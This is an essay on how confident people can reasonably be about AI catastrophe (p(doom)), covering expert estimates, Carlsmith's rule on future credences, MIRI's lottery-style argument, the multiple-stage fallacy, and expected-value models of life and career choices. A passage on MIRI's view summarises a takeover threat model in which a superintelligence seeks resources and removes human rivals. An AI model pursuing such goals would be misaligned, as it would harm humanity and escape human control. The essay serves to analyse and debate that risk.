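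People are rightly more than 99% sure of many things, such as that their street will still be there tomorrow, because they have seen it there on thousands of mornings. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the death rates that John Graunt calculated from London's parish records in 1662, which anyone with the same records could check. Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, though a forecaster could at least test their 99% claims on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. It would take several hundred such questions to distinguish 99% from 97%, and tens of thousands to check 99.99%.

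Most beliefs that deserve 99% confidence also have few well-informed opponents, but many well-informed people reject a p(doom) that high. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* (March 2023) listed estimates from people who all took the danger seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill 3%, Paul Christiano 10% to 20%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI for over two decades, seemed to be above 90%. Insiders' estimates from autumn 2026 vary about as widely.

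A single expert's figures can also vary widely. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments the risk is 10% over the next 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought it was more than 50%. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, said in 2023 that the risk was probably between 10% and 90%.

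Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% may have good reasons for thinking that the people at 20% are mistaken. But if they allow even a one-in-five chance that those people are reading the evidence better, their estimate should fall to about 83%, the weighted average of the two figures. Likewise, someone at 2% who sees a one-in-ten chance that the people at 90% have judged the evidence correctly should move to about 11%.

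### Doom predictions that failed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that people have often played down catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replied that many predicted catastrophes never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

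A failed forecast like that is a reason to trust the forecaster's next argument less. It lowers the first number in the formula but doesn't change q. The Guardian similarly acknowledged that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger, and still be right.

Survivorship also distorts the record of failed predictions. If 1,000 planets each faced a danger with a 90% chance of wiping out their inhabitants, about 100 would survive, and historians on all of them would report that every prediction of extinction had failed. They would report the same if the chance had been 1%. As *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* points out, nobody knows how many past civilisations like ours went extinct, so we have no base rate for correcting the record.

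People can look back on a prediction of human extinction only if it was wrong, but this isn't true of predictions of lesser disasters. If Malthus had been right, many people would have survived to write about it, so his failed prediction is fair evidence that alarming forecasts tend to be exaggerated. Y2K is harder to judge because programmers spent years repairing software before the date arrived, and a warning that people act on can look false afterwards.

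### How a belief should change over time

Many people who had not worried about AI became alarmed when they first used GPT-4. In an essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change, Carlsmith argued that such alarm is often a sign of bad reasoning, because people who already expected AI to improve quickly shouldn't have been much more frightened when they saw it improve.

His argument uses the rule of probability that your current credence must equal the average of the credences you might hold in future, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. If you expect next year's evidence to raise your estimate on average, you already have a reason to raise it today. You may still be able to predict the direction of the change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper will probably go up to 100%, but they have a 1% chance of dropping to 0%, so the average is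 still 99%.

The rule limits how likely a large change can be. Suppose someone's credence is 5% and has a chance c of ever reaching 50%. For each possible future, take their credence when it first reaches 50%, or their final credence if it never does. These credences must average 5%. The futures that reach 50% contribute at least c × 50% to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So c × 50% is at most 5%, and c is at most 10%.

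The same reasoning applies to the credence in survival of someone at 90%, which is 10%. They should give at most a 20% chance to that credence ever rising to 50%, which would bring their p(doom) down to 50%. They should also give this at least a 10% chance, because in the tenth of futures without doom, their p(doom) should be near zero once the 20 years are over. The person at 30% can give up to a 60% chance to ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith notes that someone at 99.99% should think it very unlikely, 1% at most, that they will ever drop to 99%.

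People who feel nearly certain can use the rule to test themselves. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% might ask what they would believe if governments banned the most dangerous AI training, or if researchers found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals. If they think there is a 10% chance of news like this, and it would lower their estimate to 50%, their estimate now can't be higher than 95%.

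Carlsmith applied the test to his own first estimate, which he got by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. He had put the chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of doom at 5%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of doom if such AI arrives. This implied that if he met machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine. He expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% was too low.

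He warned against applying the rule too mechanically. A small risk can grow predictably for a while. Someone in a boat might be 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead and give any waterfall a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8%, but it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears marking the river as safe. Fear can also be a bad guide. A person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today because they know they will panic on the plane. And someone who finds that their old estimate was wrong should change it at once, even if that makes them look inconsistent.

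### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think doom is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, with methods like today's. MIRI says its research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments soon take aggressive action. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be completely sure. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which is the right warning even though the friend might conceivably survive.

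Their claim is also conditional. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends separating the chance of doom if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. Someone might put the first at 95%, the chance that we build it that way at 70%, and the chance of doom otherwise at 10%. Their overall p(doom) would be about 70%, so they could accept nearly everything in the book and still be well below the 90% case.

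In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who say that nobody can predict the future by arguing that some parts of it are easy to predict. In a passage quoted by Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that anyone can predict you will lose the lottery without knowing which numbers you will choose or which will come up. Similarly, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, without knowing where each molecule will be.

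MIRI makes the same argument about AI. We can't tell what goals a superintelligence would have, but almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, and people use resources and might build a rival AI. Humanity therefore loses in most of the possible outcomes. On this view, calling the odds 50-50 because we don't know the outcome is like giving yourself an even chance in the lottery because you will either win or lose.

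In terms of the formula, this is an argument that q is high. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refuting one story of an AI takeover makes us safe, because the prediction never depended on that story. Someone who is 80% confident in a particular story, but would still put doom at 95% if it were wrong, has a total estimate of about 98%.

But the lottery prediction also depends on a model. We are sure of it because we know how many combinations there are and how the draw works, and because millions of players lose every week. If you find a ticket in the street and can't tell whether it is for the national lottery or a village raffle with ten entries, you can't be nearly as sure that it will lose. With AI, we are unsure how closely a trained system's goals resemble a random draw from all possible goals. Developers choose among systems by how they behave. MIRI thinks this shapes the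 behaviour without instilling the intended goals, and it may be right. Even if the lottery argument removes our doubts about the details, we still have to decide how far to trust the comparison. Someone who gives it an 85% chance of being apt, and puts the chance of doom at 97% if it is and 20% if it isn't, ends up at about 85% overall.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could lead to ruin in many ways. He thinks humanity will survive only if researchers solve the technical problem of giving AGI the right goals, the organisations that build it manage it safely, and someone has a strategy for preventing others from destroying the world with theirs. Failing at any one of these is enough for ruin, which he considers more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.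 If each of the three independently had a 40% chance of success, humanity's chance of survival would be 6.4%.

The tasks are not independent, as Soares says, because a civilisation competent enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of three tasks has an 80% chance of going right, and that otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each task still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance of survival is 12.4%, compared with 6.4% if the tasks were independent. Soares accepts that listing more tasks can't lower the chance of survival indefinitely, because he might be wrong about how competent humanity will be. He thinks that unlikely, so his confidence depends heavily on one judgement about people and institutions.

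### The multiple stage fallacy

Sceptics can make their own list of things that must be true for doom to happen. Kraus (2025) took a similar approach in reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A reader who gave each of three such questions an 80% chance of turning out as the book's argument requires would put the chance of doom at 51%, far below "upward of 90%".

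Yudkowsky thinks this kind of multiplication often misleads. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that described six stages at which his campaign could fail. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives about a 1.6% chance of surviving all six. Trump won, and Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses Silver's article to illustrate a general mistake.

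According to an explanation quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), the most important part of the mistake is ignoring how success at one stage changes the odds at the next. If Trump won most of the spring primaries, he would be a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August, so Silver should have given him far higher chances at the later stages.

People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the party convention. The 90% would have sounded rash without a market to support it. But someone who refuses to go above 80% at any stage will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, however likely it really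 is. Arbital warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. The advice to be careful with 99% can do harm if someone applies it to every stage and then multiplies.

This is a good reason to check the steps of a low estimate, but it isn't evidence for a high one. Carlsmith avoided the first mistake by making his six premises conditional on one another. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, thought a low figure from a breakdown with few steps, such as Carlsmith's, could have two explanations. The method may be biased, or doom may really require several separate things to happen, as when AI first causes a catastrophe and the catastrophe then kills everyone. He was uneasy about people who considered only bias. Someone who is 70% confident in a breakdown that gives 5%, and would otherwise put the chance of doom at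 40%, gets about 16%. Allowing for bias has tripled their estimate, but it is still far below 90%.

Lists of routes to doom are open to the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each make doom 89% likely, but if the true figure for each is 5%, the total is 40%. People find it hard to tell 5% from 20% for an event that has never happened, and a long list of routes compounds small errors in the same direction, just as a long list of stages does. Both kinds of list can produce almost any answer, so it would be unwise to be nearly certain based on either.

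### Why the same doubt keeps estimates above zero

Ord and his colleagues developed their formula for very low estimates. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

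The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that the chance of a mistake in any such estimate is far larger than the estimate itself, so nobody can honestly hold a credence like 10⁻⁴⁰. This doesn't mean that the collider was dangerous, since the chance of disaster if the estimate is mistaken could also be tiny.

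The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of doom from AI at one in five million, though he now considers even that too high and doubts that such estimates make sense. Carlsmith notes that, by the rule about future credences, someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The same rule applies to a sceptic who says they would worry if the leading journals published the argument. If they think there is a 10% chance of that, and that it would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

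Some people argue, without estimating a probability, that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that doom from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other specific future, and that we should therefore go ahead with AI. Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than success, so people get gloomier the longer they talk about the future.

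Alexander asked his readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it was going to do would comfort nobody. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, with "kill all humans" as one of them, would not show that the risk was 1%. The possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimate just by making the list longer.

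Alexander expected some readers to appeal to base rates. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species of human has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and using those cases instead would put the rate near 100%. Base rates can't settle the question without an argument for choosing one comparison over the other. His own estimate was 33%, and he wanted Cowen to say whether "distant" meant 33%, 5% or 1%.

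Cowen is right that arguing about a subject at length can create a false sense of knowing it. This is another reason to put less trust in an argument for 99%, and it applies to very low estimates too. Alexander went too far when he added that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. If AI could lead to extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, or neither, giving each outcome 50% adds up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, and people who estimate p(doom) aren't totally ignorant.

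### What a probability below one leaves undecided

Because the argument for doom might contain a mistake, almost anyone's p(doom) stays below one, as Barak's rule for individuals requires. But knowing that it is below one isn't enough to settle how anyone should live. Correcting an estimate from 99% to 83% makes the chance of survival about 17 times as large, yet the advice under Barak's rule is the same at both figures. Someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project would want to know which figure was right. To use the answer, they would also have to know what the project is worth to them if doom comes and if it doesn't, and what else they could do with the ten years.

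## When a probability should change what a person does

We can put Barak's argument from lack of control into a small model. Let a be a way of living, and p the person's p(doom) over the next 20 years. U(a) is how good that life is for them if doom doesn't happen, and D is how good it is if doom does. The expected value of living that way is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

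V(a) = (1 − p) × U(a) + p × D

Barak treated doom as beyond a private person's control, so in the model neither its probability, p, nor its value, D, depends on how the person lives, a. The term p × D is then the same for every way of living, and 1 − p multiplies every U(a) equally. The way of living that is best without doom therefore has the highest expected value at any p below one.

Suppose someone can move to a city they love or stay where they are. They score moving at 100 and staying at 80 if there is no AI catastrophe, and both at 10 if there is one.

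| p(doom) | Value of moving | Value of staying | Advantage of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5 | 76.5 | 19 |
| 30% | 73 | 59 | 14 |
| 90% | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The person should move in all three running cases. At 99% moving is still better, but by so little that a small consideration they left out could reverse the choice. This is the reading on which it matters that p is "bounded away from one". If p is at least ε below one, the advantage of moving is at least ε × 20 points. A margin of ten percentage points guarantees an advantage of two points, and the person can ask whether anything they left out is worth more than that.

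The argument fails if the person can change the probability of catastrophe, if their choice would still matter should one happen, or if that choice requires a sacrifice now for a benefit that comes only later.

### Changing the probability

A commenter on *You will be OK* imagined a sailor warning his captain about an iceberg. The ship's best engineers put the chance of a collision in the next five to ten minutes at 80%. The captain tells him to focus on the 20% chance that they miss it, since they are doomed otherwise. The sailor protests that if he thinks about the 80%, he might be able to do something about it.

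Suppose a ship's captain has an 80% chance of a collision if he stays on course and a 30% chance if he steers away. A safe crossing is worth 100 if he stays on course and 95 if he steers away, because of the delay, and a collision is worth nothing. If he considers only the possibilities without a collision, he stays on course, because 100 is more than 95. But the expected value of staying on course is only 20, compared with 66.5 for steering away. His mistake is to treat the chance of a collision as fixed when it depends on what he does.

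The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake about an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. But studying makes him more likely to pass. To compare his options properly, he has to weight the outcomes of studying using the chance of passing if he studies, and the outcomes of not studying using the chance of passing if he doesn't.

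During the bombing of London in the Second World War, many people there reasoned like the student, as the philosopher Michael Dummett recalled in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). They thought a shelter wouldn't help if a bomb "had your number on it", meaning it was going to kill you, and that you didn't need one otherwise. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) points out that whether a bomb has your number on it may well depend on whether you take precautions. The Stoic Chrysippus gave much the same answer to the idle argument, an ancient version of this reasoning.

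Barak avoided this mistake by limiting his advice to doom that is beyond a person's control. The captain can affect whether the ship hits the iceberg, so the advice doesn't apply to him. The iceberg story is a good objection only to the extent that Barak's readers resemble the captain. Most people are more like passengers, who can't steer the ship but can raise the alarm. But some readers of LessWrong work on AI safety or could do so, and they have more influence than most people, as does Barak himself.

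In the comments on Mahajan's essay *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, one person said they believed p(doom) was approximately the same whatever they personally did. Another thought that nobody could expect to lower it by a full percentage point, but that 0.01% or 0.0001% was a reasonable target. Someone replied that 1% might be realistic for a few leading people in the field, such as Neel Nanda. These figures are guesses, but p(doom) could fall by any of these amounts and still be "approximately" the same. A reduction of 0.0001%, or one in a million, is too small for anyone to notice, and whether it should affect a decision depends on how much good it would do and what the person would have to give up to achieve it.

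A career meant to lower the risk could also raise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on making it more capable, which he thinks makes things worse. One of Barak's commenters argued that even real safety work can backfire, because a company's owners will accept a certain level of risk and respond to safer systems by moving faster. If a career has a 60% chance of lowering p by two in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.4 in a million.

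### Choices that matter even if the worst happens

Barak said that nuclear war either happens or doesn't, and that if it doesn't, people don't feel it at all. A commenter objected that nuclear war is exactly the kind of danger where preparation matters. The commenter thought nuclear war was always extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that fairly simple precautions would have made a person much more likely to survive.

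Other readers doubted this. One thought a large war would break supply chains for a long time and that most people would not survive that. The first commenter replied that the United States already holds six months to a year of food in local stockpiles and could extend this to two or three years fairly cheaply. Another reader asked about nuclear winter and where farmers would get phosphate fertiliser. Nobody settled how many people shelters would have saved, but if they would have saved anyone, D depends on a.

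The size of a probability can directly affect whether a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a shelter would raise a family's chance of surviving a nuclear war from 40% to 60%. If the chance of war is 5%, building the shelter adds one percentage point to their overall chance of survival. It adds six points if the chance of war is 30%, and 18 points if it is 90%. If the shelter is expensive, the family might sensibly build it at 90% but not at 5%.

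(An air-raid shelter can seem to belong with the captain's mistake, since it lowers a person's chance of being killed. It makes no difference to the sums whether we say that the shelter lowers the probability of dying or that it improves the outcome of a raid, provided that we count the effect once.)

Barak replied that the American plan to build fallout shelters for most citizens lost its funding in the 1970s, so most people did not spend much time preparing for nuclear war. He wrote that perhaps the government should have built the shelters and people should have campaigned for them, but that it would still have been wise to live day to day without being gripped by fear. This is a good defence of his advice about worry, because a family can build a shelter and then stop thinking about it. But it doesn't justify the assumption that nothing a person does matters if the bad outcome arrives.

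That assumption is more plausible for AI doom. The commenter who defended shelters agreed that AI risk is much closer to all-or-nothing than nuclear war, and no shelter helps anyone survive extinction. Barak told another reader that he expects people's fortunes under AI to be highly correlated, so that we mostly all get lucky or all get unlucky. If he is right, one household can do little to come out ahead of the others.

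But *D* also includes the years before doom. One reader of Barak's post wanted to know whether everyone was going to die so that they could comfort other people, be grateful for the time left and live without regrets. For this reader, *D* depends a good deal on *a*.

Mowshowitz argues that people have no good way to give up a lot in a normal future in return for a much better life if the future is short. He thinks it makes sense to do the most important things on a list of lifetime ambitions early, but that the returns fall quickly after that, because living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or perhaps a month but not for years. Even people who expect doom within a decade would have to live with the consequences for a long time.

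Bad outcomes short of doom should be treated separately from doom. A commenter mentioned a world of massive inequality, where people's actions now might greatly affect how they fare. In the model, such a world belongs to U(a), which should therefore be an average over all futures without doom, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who estimates U(a) by imagining only the pleasant futures may choose badly, even if doom never comes and they never had any influence over it.

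### Paying now for a later reward

A young lawyer could work very long hours for ten years to become a partner in her firm. She expects to lose one unit of happiness in each of those years and to gain one unit a year for the following 20. Without any risk of doom, she gives up ten units and gets 20 back. But the sacrifice comes first, so if doom happens in year ten, she loses the ten units and gets none back.

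Strictly speaking, this is another case in which D depends on a. The shelter improves a person's life if the bad outcome happens, and the lawyer's long hours make hers worse. With a constant hazard rate, she can calculate her chance of still being around to enjoy the reward. (The calculation assumes that doom would end the benefit of her partnership, and that the hazard rate stays the same after year 20.)

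| p(doom) within 20 years | Chance of no doom by year 10 | By year 20 | By year 30 | Expected gain per unit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 84% | 70% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 32% | 10% | 3% | 0.4 |

If she is right about what she would give up and what she would gain, she should put in the long hours when her p(doom) is below the break-even point of about 62%, as it is at 5% or 30%. At 90% she should not, because she can expect to get back less than half of what she gives up.

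This contradicts the simple model, in which every p below one supports the same choice, and shows why the lawyer needs to know when a catastrophe might happen as well as how likely it is. If all the danger came after year 30, even a very high p(doom) would not affect her reward. If it all came in the first five years, she might still come out ahead, because she would either lose at most five units or survive to collect all 20. Saving money is similar, except that a saver can usually spend some of it early.

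A long plan can also be worthwhile at a moderate risk even if the reward is not far larger than what a person gives up for it. A single benefit that arrives in ten years has to be worth 1.03 times what the person gives up today if the risk is 5%, 1.2 times if it is 30%, and 3.2 times if it is 90%. Many plans that people would seriously consider easily meet the first two thresholds, but far fewer meet the third.

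Some long plans also have immediate benefits. Mowshowitz thinks that being unprepared for a normal future is stressful, and that it matters to the people who love or work with the unprepared person. If the lawyer enjoys having a plan, or is already proud of her progress in the second year, the calculations above underestimate what she gets if time runs out. They overestimate it if she would otherwise have spent those evenings with a parent who won't be alive in ten years, regardless of what happens with AI.

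### Control as well as size

The commenter who persuaded Barak to agree that unlikely dangers can deserve precautions also gave the example of smoking. People avoid it even though the commenter thought their chance of dying of lung cancer was well under 50%. The commenter considered a risk not worth thinking about if its probability was "well under 1%", but added that a big question is whether you can reasonably affect it.

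Barak's advice about seatbelts also depended on having some control, and both were right that control matters. Because it does, no single percentage can be the threshold for acting. A private person can do almost nothing about an asteroid that has a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and that nobody can deflect. But if a gas leak has a 0.01% chance of killing them, and a five-minute check would prevent that, the check is worth doing. For someone with 50 years left to live, it saves about 44 hours of life in expectation.

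We can value a seatbelt in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver with 50 years left has a 0.5% chance of dying in a car crash and that wearing a belt halves it. If a fatal crash would take the full 50 years, the belt adds about 46 days to the driver's expected life. Fastening it takes five seconds on each of 1,000 trips a year, or just under three days over the 50 years.

Now suppose that this driver's p(doom) is 30%, 60 times the risk from cars, and that a career in AI safety would lower it by one in a million. Fifty years is about 26 million minutes, so the career would add about 26 minutes to the driver's expected life. Wearing a seat belt adds 2,500 times as much, even though it protects against a much smaller risk.

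Even 26 minutes is an overestimate, because it assumes that the driver would lose all 50 years to doom. If doom came in year ten, only 40 years would be at stake and the gain would be 21 minutes. Doom as defined here also includes a loss of control in which people go on living.

The person's starting p(doom) does not affect this calculation. Lowering it from 5% to 4.9999% gives the same 26 minutes as lowering it from 90% to 89.9999%. The starting figure matters only if it is evidence of how easily a person can change it. At 90%, for example, the problem may be so hard that one more researcher achieves less than they would at 30%, or so neglected that they achieve more.

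The table applies the sum to the effects that Mahajan's readers guessed. The last column assumes a 40-year career at 1,800 hours a year.

| Reduction in p(doom) | Expected life gained | Gain per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percentage points (one in a million) | 26 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000) | 44 hours | 2 seconds |
| 1 percentage point | 6 months | under 4 minutes |

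Most people have to work, so the useful comparison is between a job in AI safety and the job they would otherwise have. If AI safety suits them equally well, the extra life expectancy from reducing the risk is a small point in its favour. If it means sitting through one more dull half-hour meeting in 40 years, a one-in-a-million reduction no longer makes up for it. A purely selfish person would therefore choose almost entirely on pay, interest and colleagues. This calculation leaves out what the reduction is worth to everyone else, and most people who take up such work do it at least partly for others.

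### Whether similar people's choices count

A commenter on Mahajan's essay suggested that people who think alike tend to decide alike, so each of them could choose as if deciding for the whole group. The commenter took this idea from Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. If 1,000 similar people each lower p by one in a million, together they lower it by one in 1,000. That is worth about 18 days of expected life to each of them, compared with 26 minutes for one person acting alone.

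This way of counting is wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people who think exactly alike and have no contact. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Someone's decision to work on AI safety may likewise be a sign that 999 others are deciding the same way, but it doesn't affect what they decide. On the causal view, the decision is still worth 26 minutes to the person making it.

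Some philosophers reject causal decision theory because of cases like this. But another commenter raised a practical doubt that applies whichever theory is right. People seldom have the same information or predict one another's reasoning correctly, and a small difference in when they expect powerful AI can lead them to different choices. So the group whose decisions are correlated may be much smaller than 1,000.

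Persuading others to act counts towards a person's effect on either theory. One reader told Mahajan that five people from Georgia Tech were doing AI safety research partly because of him. If each of them lowers p by one in a million and would not otherwise have started, his effect is five in a million before counting any research he does himself. One commenter doubted that anyone could measure such an effect and preferred to compare people's contributions, and was certain that Nanda had done more so far. The reply was that one person can do more than another while both still fall far short of what is needed.

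### One more hour of attention

Careers are an unusually large commitment, and most people face a smaller choice, such as whether to spend another hour on AI risk this week. That hour might lower p by a small amount δ. It might also improve the person's life without doom by ΔU, or improve it with doom by ΔD. For small changes, the total gain is approximately

gain = δ × (U − D) + (1 − p) × ΔU + p × ΔD

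The hour is worth spending if this gain is larger than the value of the best other thing the person would have done with the time, which might be sleep, paid work or dinner with a friend.

An hour spent learning which parts of one's job AI is likely to take over is mostly useful if doom doesn't happen, so its benefit keeps 95% of its value when p(doom) is 5%, 70% when it is 30%, and 10% when it is 90%. Dinner with a friend is enjoyable right away, so it keeps nearly all its value at any of these probabilities. The higher p(doom) is, the more useful the hour of preparation has to be to justify missing dinner.

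People often don't know whether they can affect a risk until they have thought about it, so part of the value of thinking about it is finding out. If a newcomer's first hour of reading has a 5% chance of leading to a better decision, and that decision is worth as much to them as 100 free hours, then the reading is worth five free hours, more than the one it takes. If the chance has fallen to 0.1% by the fiftieth hour, another hour of reading is worth only six minutes.

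If someone reads alarming posts for two hours every evening, and nothing they read in the past three months has changed a vote, a donation or a plan, they have little reason to expect tonight's posts to do so. They could use the time to see a friend or go to bed early.

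## Whether a small chance can claim most of a person's working life

A person with 50 years left to live who lowers p(doom) by one in a million gains about 26 minutes of expected life. But the same reduction benefits about 8 billion people. If doom means extinction, the reduction saves 8,000 of them in expectation (8 billion divided by a million). No one could identify those 8,000 people, because the work will almost certainly make no difference and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone.

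Over a 40-year career, 8,000 lives is about one life for every nine hours of work. The worker's own share of that benefit is only 0.02 seconds of life per hour worked. A purely selfish person would be right to ignore it, while someone who cares about strangers might struggle to find a better job, even if the two agree completely about the probability.

Charitable donations give a sense of how large 8,000 lives is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, a well-paid person who gave $20,000 a year for 40 years would save 160 people. The AI safety career does 50 times as much good, and would still match the donations if it lowered p(doom) by one in 50 million.

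### Where the estimates of personal effect come from

The one-in-a-million figure, or 0.0001%, began as a guess by one of Mahajan's readers, and the highest figure in that exchange, 1%, was Mahajan's own guess. A career saves an expected 8,000 lives at 0.0001% and 80 million at 1%, but nobody derived either percentage from data.

The two ends of the range may be closer than they look. One reader thought that success might depend on a few key people who can't know in advance that they are key. If one newcomer in 10,000 lowers p(doom) by one percentage point and the others achieve nothing, the expected reduction per newcomer is one in a million.

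We can also estimate one person's effect by starting from the whole field. Suppose 5,000 people work on AI safety and together lower p(doom) by five percentage points. Each person then lowers it by an average of one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation. The next person to join probably adds less, because others have already taken the most promising work. The five points are also a guess, but this method rules out some answers. The 5,000 people can't lower p(doom) by an average of one percentage point each, because it can't fall by more than 100 points in total.

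The philosopher Petra Kosonen used much more cautious numbers. According to a forum *Summary* of her paper on tiny probabilities, she assumed that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year for 40 years, their career lowers the chance by one in 25 million, which is equivalent to saving 320 lives, only twice as many as the bed-net donor saves.

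Work meant to reduce the risk can also increase it, and at this scale misjudging the direction of the effect is worse than misjudging its size. Raising p(doom) by one in a million causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. A career with a 60% chance of lowering it by two in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount still saves 3,200 lives in expectation. If the chances are 45% and 55%, the career instead loses 1,600 lives in expectation, and the person doing the work would probably never notice the difference.

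Speeding up AI is the most obvious way to do harm by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people can do this through their investments as well as their careers. He advises against investing in any AI company that could be short of funds, because the investment gives it more money and ambition.

Other fields have similar problems. Thorstad (2023) points out in *High risk, low reward* that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

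### Why a higher p(doom) can make effort less useful

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, often compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the harm a problem is expected to do. Tractability is how much of that harm a given percentage increase in effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem, which determines the percentage increase one more person would add. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person can do.

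A person's p(doom) directly affects only the scale of the problem. The expected number of deaths is 400 million at 5%, 2.4 billion at 30% and 7.2 billion at 90%. But tractability may fall as p(doom) rises. Someone may be at 90% because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence or will find out in time, while someone at 5% may think most danger comes from a few careless companies that a modest law could restrain.

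Suppose 5,000 people already work on preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and a tenth more effort would remove 1% of that risk, one more person saves 8,000 lives on average. If the chance is 90% but a tenth more effort would remove only 0.01% of the risk, one more person saves 1,440 lives on average, even though the risk is 18 times as high.

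How the value of effort varies with p(doom) depends on how the effort reduces risk. The table compares two simple possibilities. In the first, a researcher removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. In the second, the researcher lowers the odds of doom by one part in 100,000, which lowers the probability by roughly p × (1 − p) divided by 100,000.

| p(doom) | Lives saved if the work removes a fixed share of the risk | Lives saved if it lowers the odds by a fixed share |
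|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| 30% | 24,000 | 16,800 |
| 90% | 72,000 | 7,200 |
| 99% | 79,200 | 792 |

The second possibility is more plausible if several things must all go right. Solving one technical problem saves nobody if humanity then fails at the next, which is almost certain when p(doom) is 99%. Under that assumption, effort does the most good when p(doom) is 50%. Neither column is evidence about AI, but anyone who argues that the work is three times as valuable at 90% as at 30% is assuming the first possibility.

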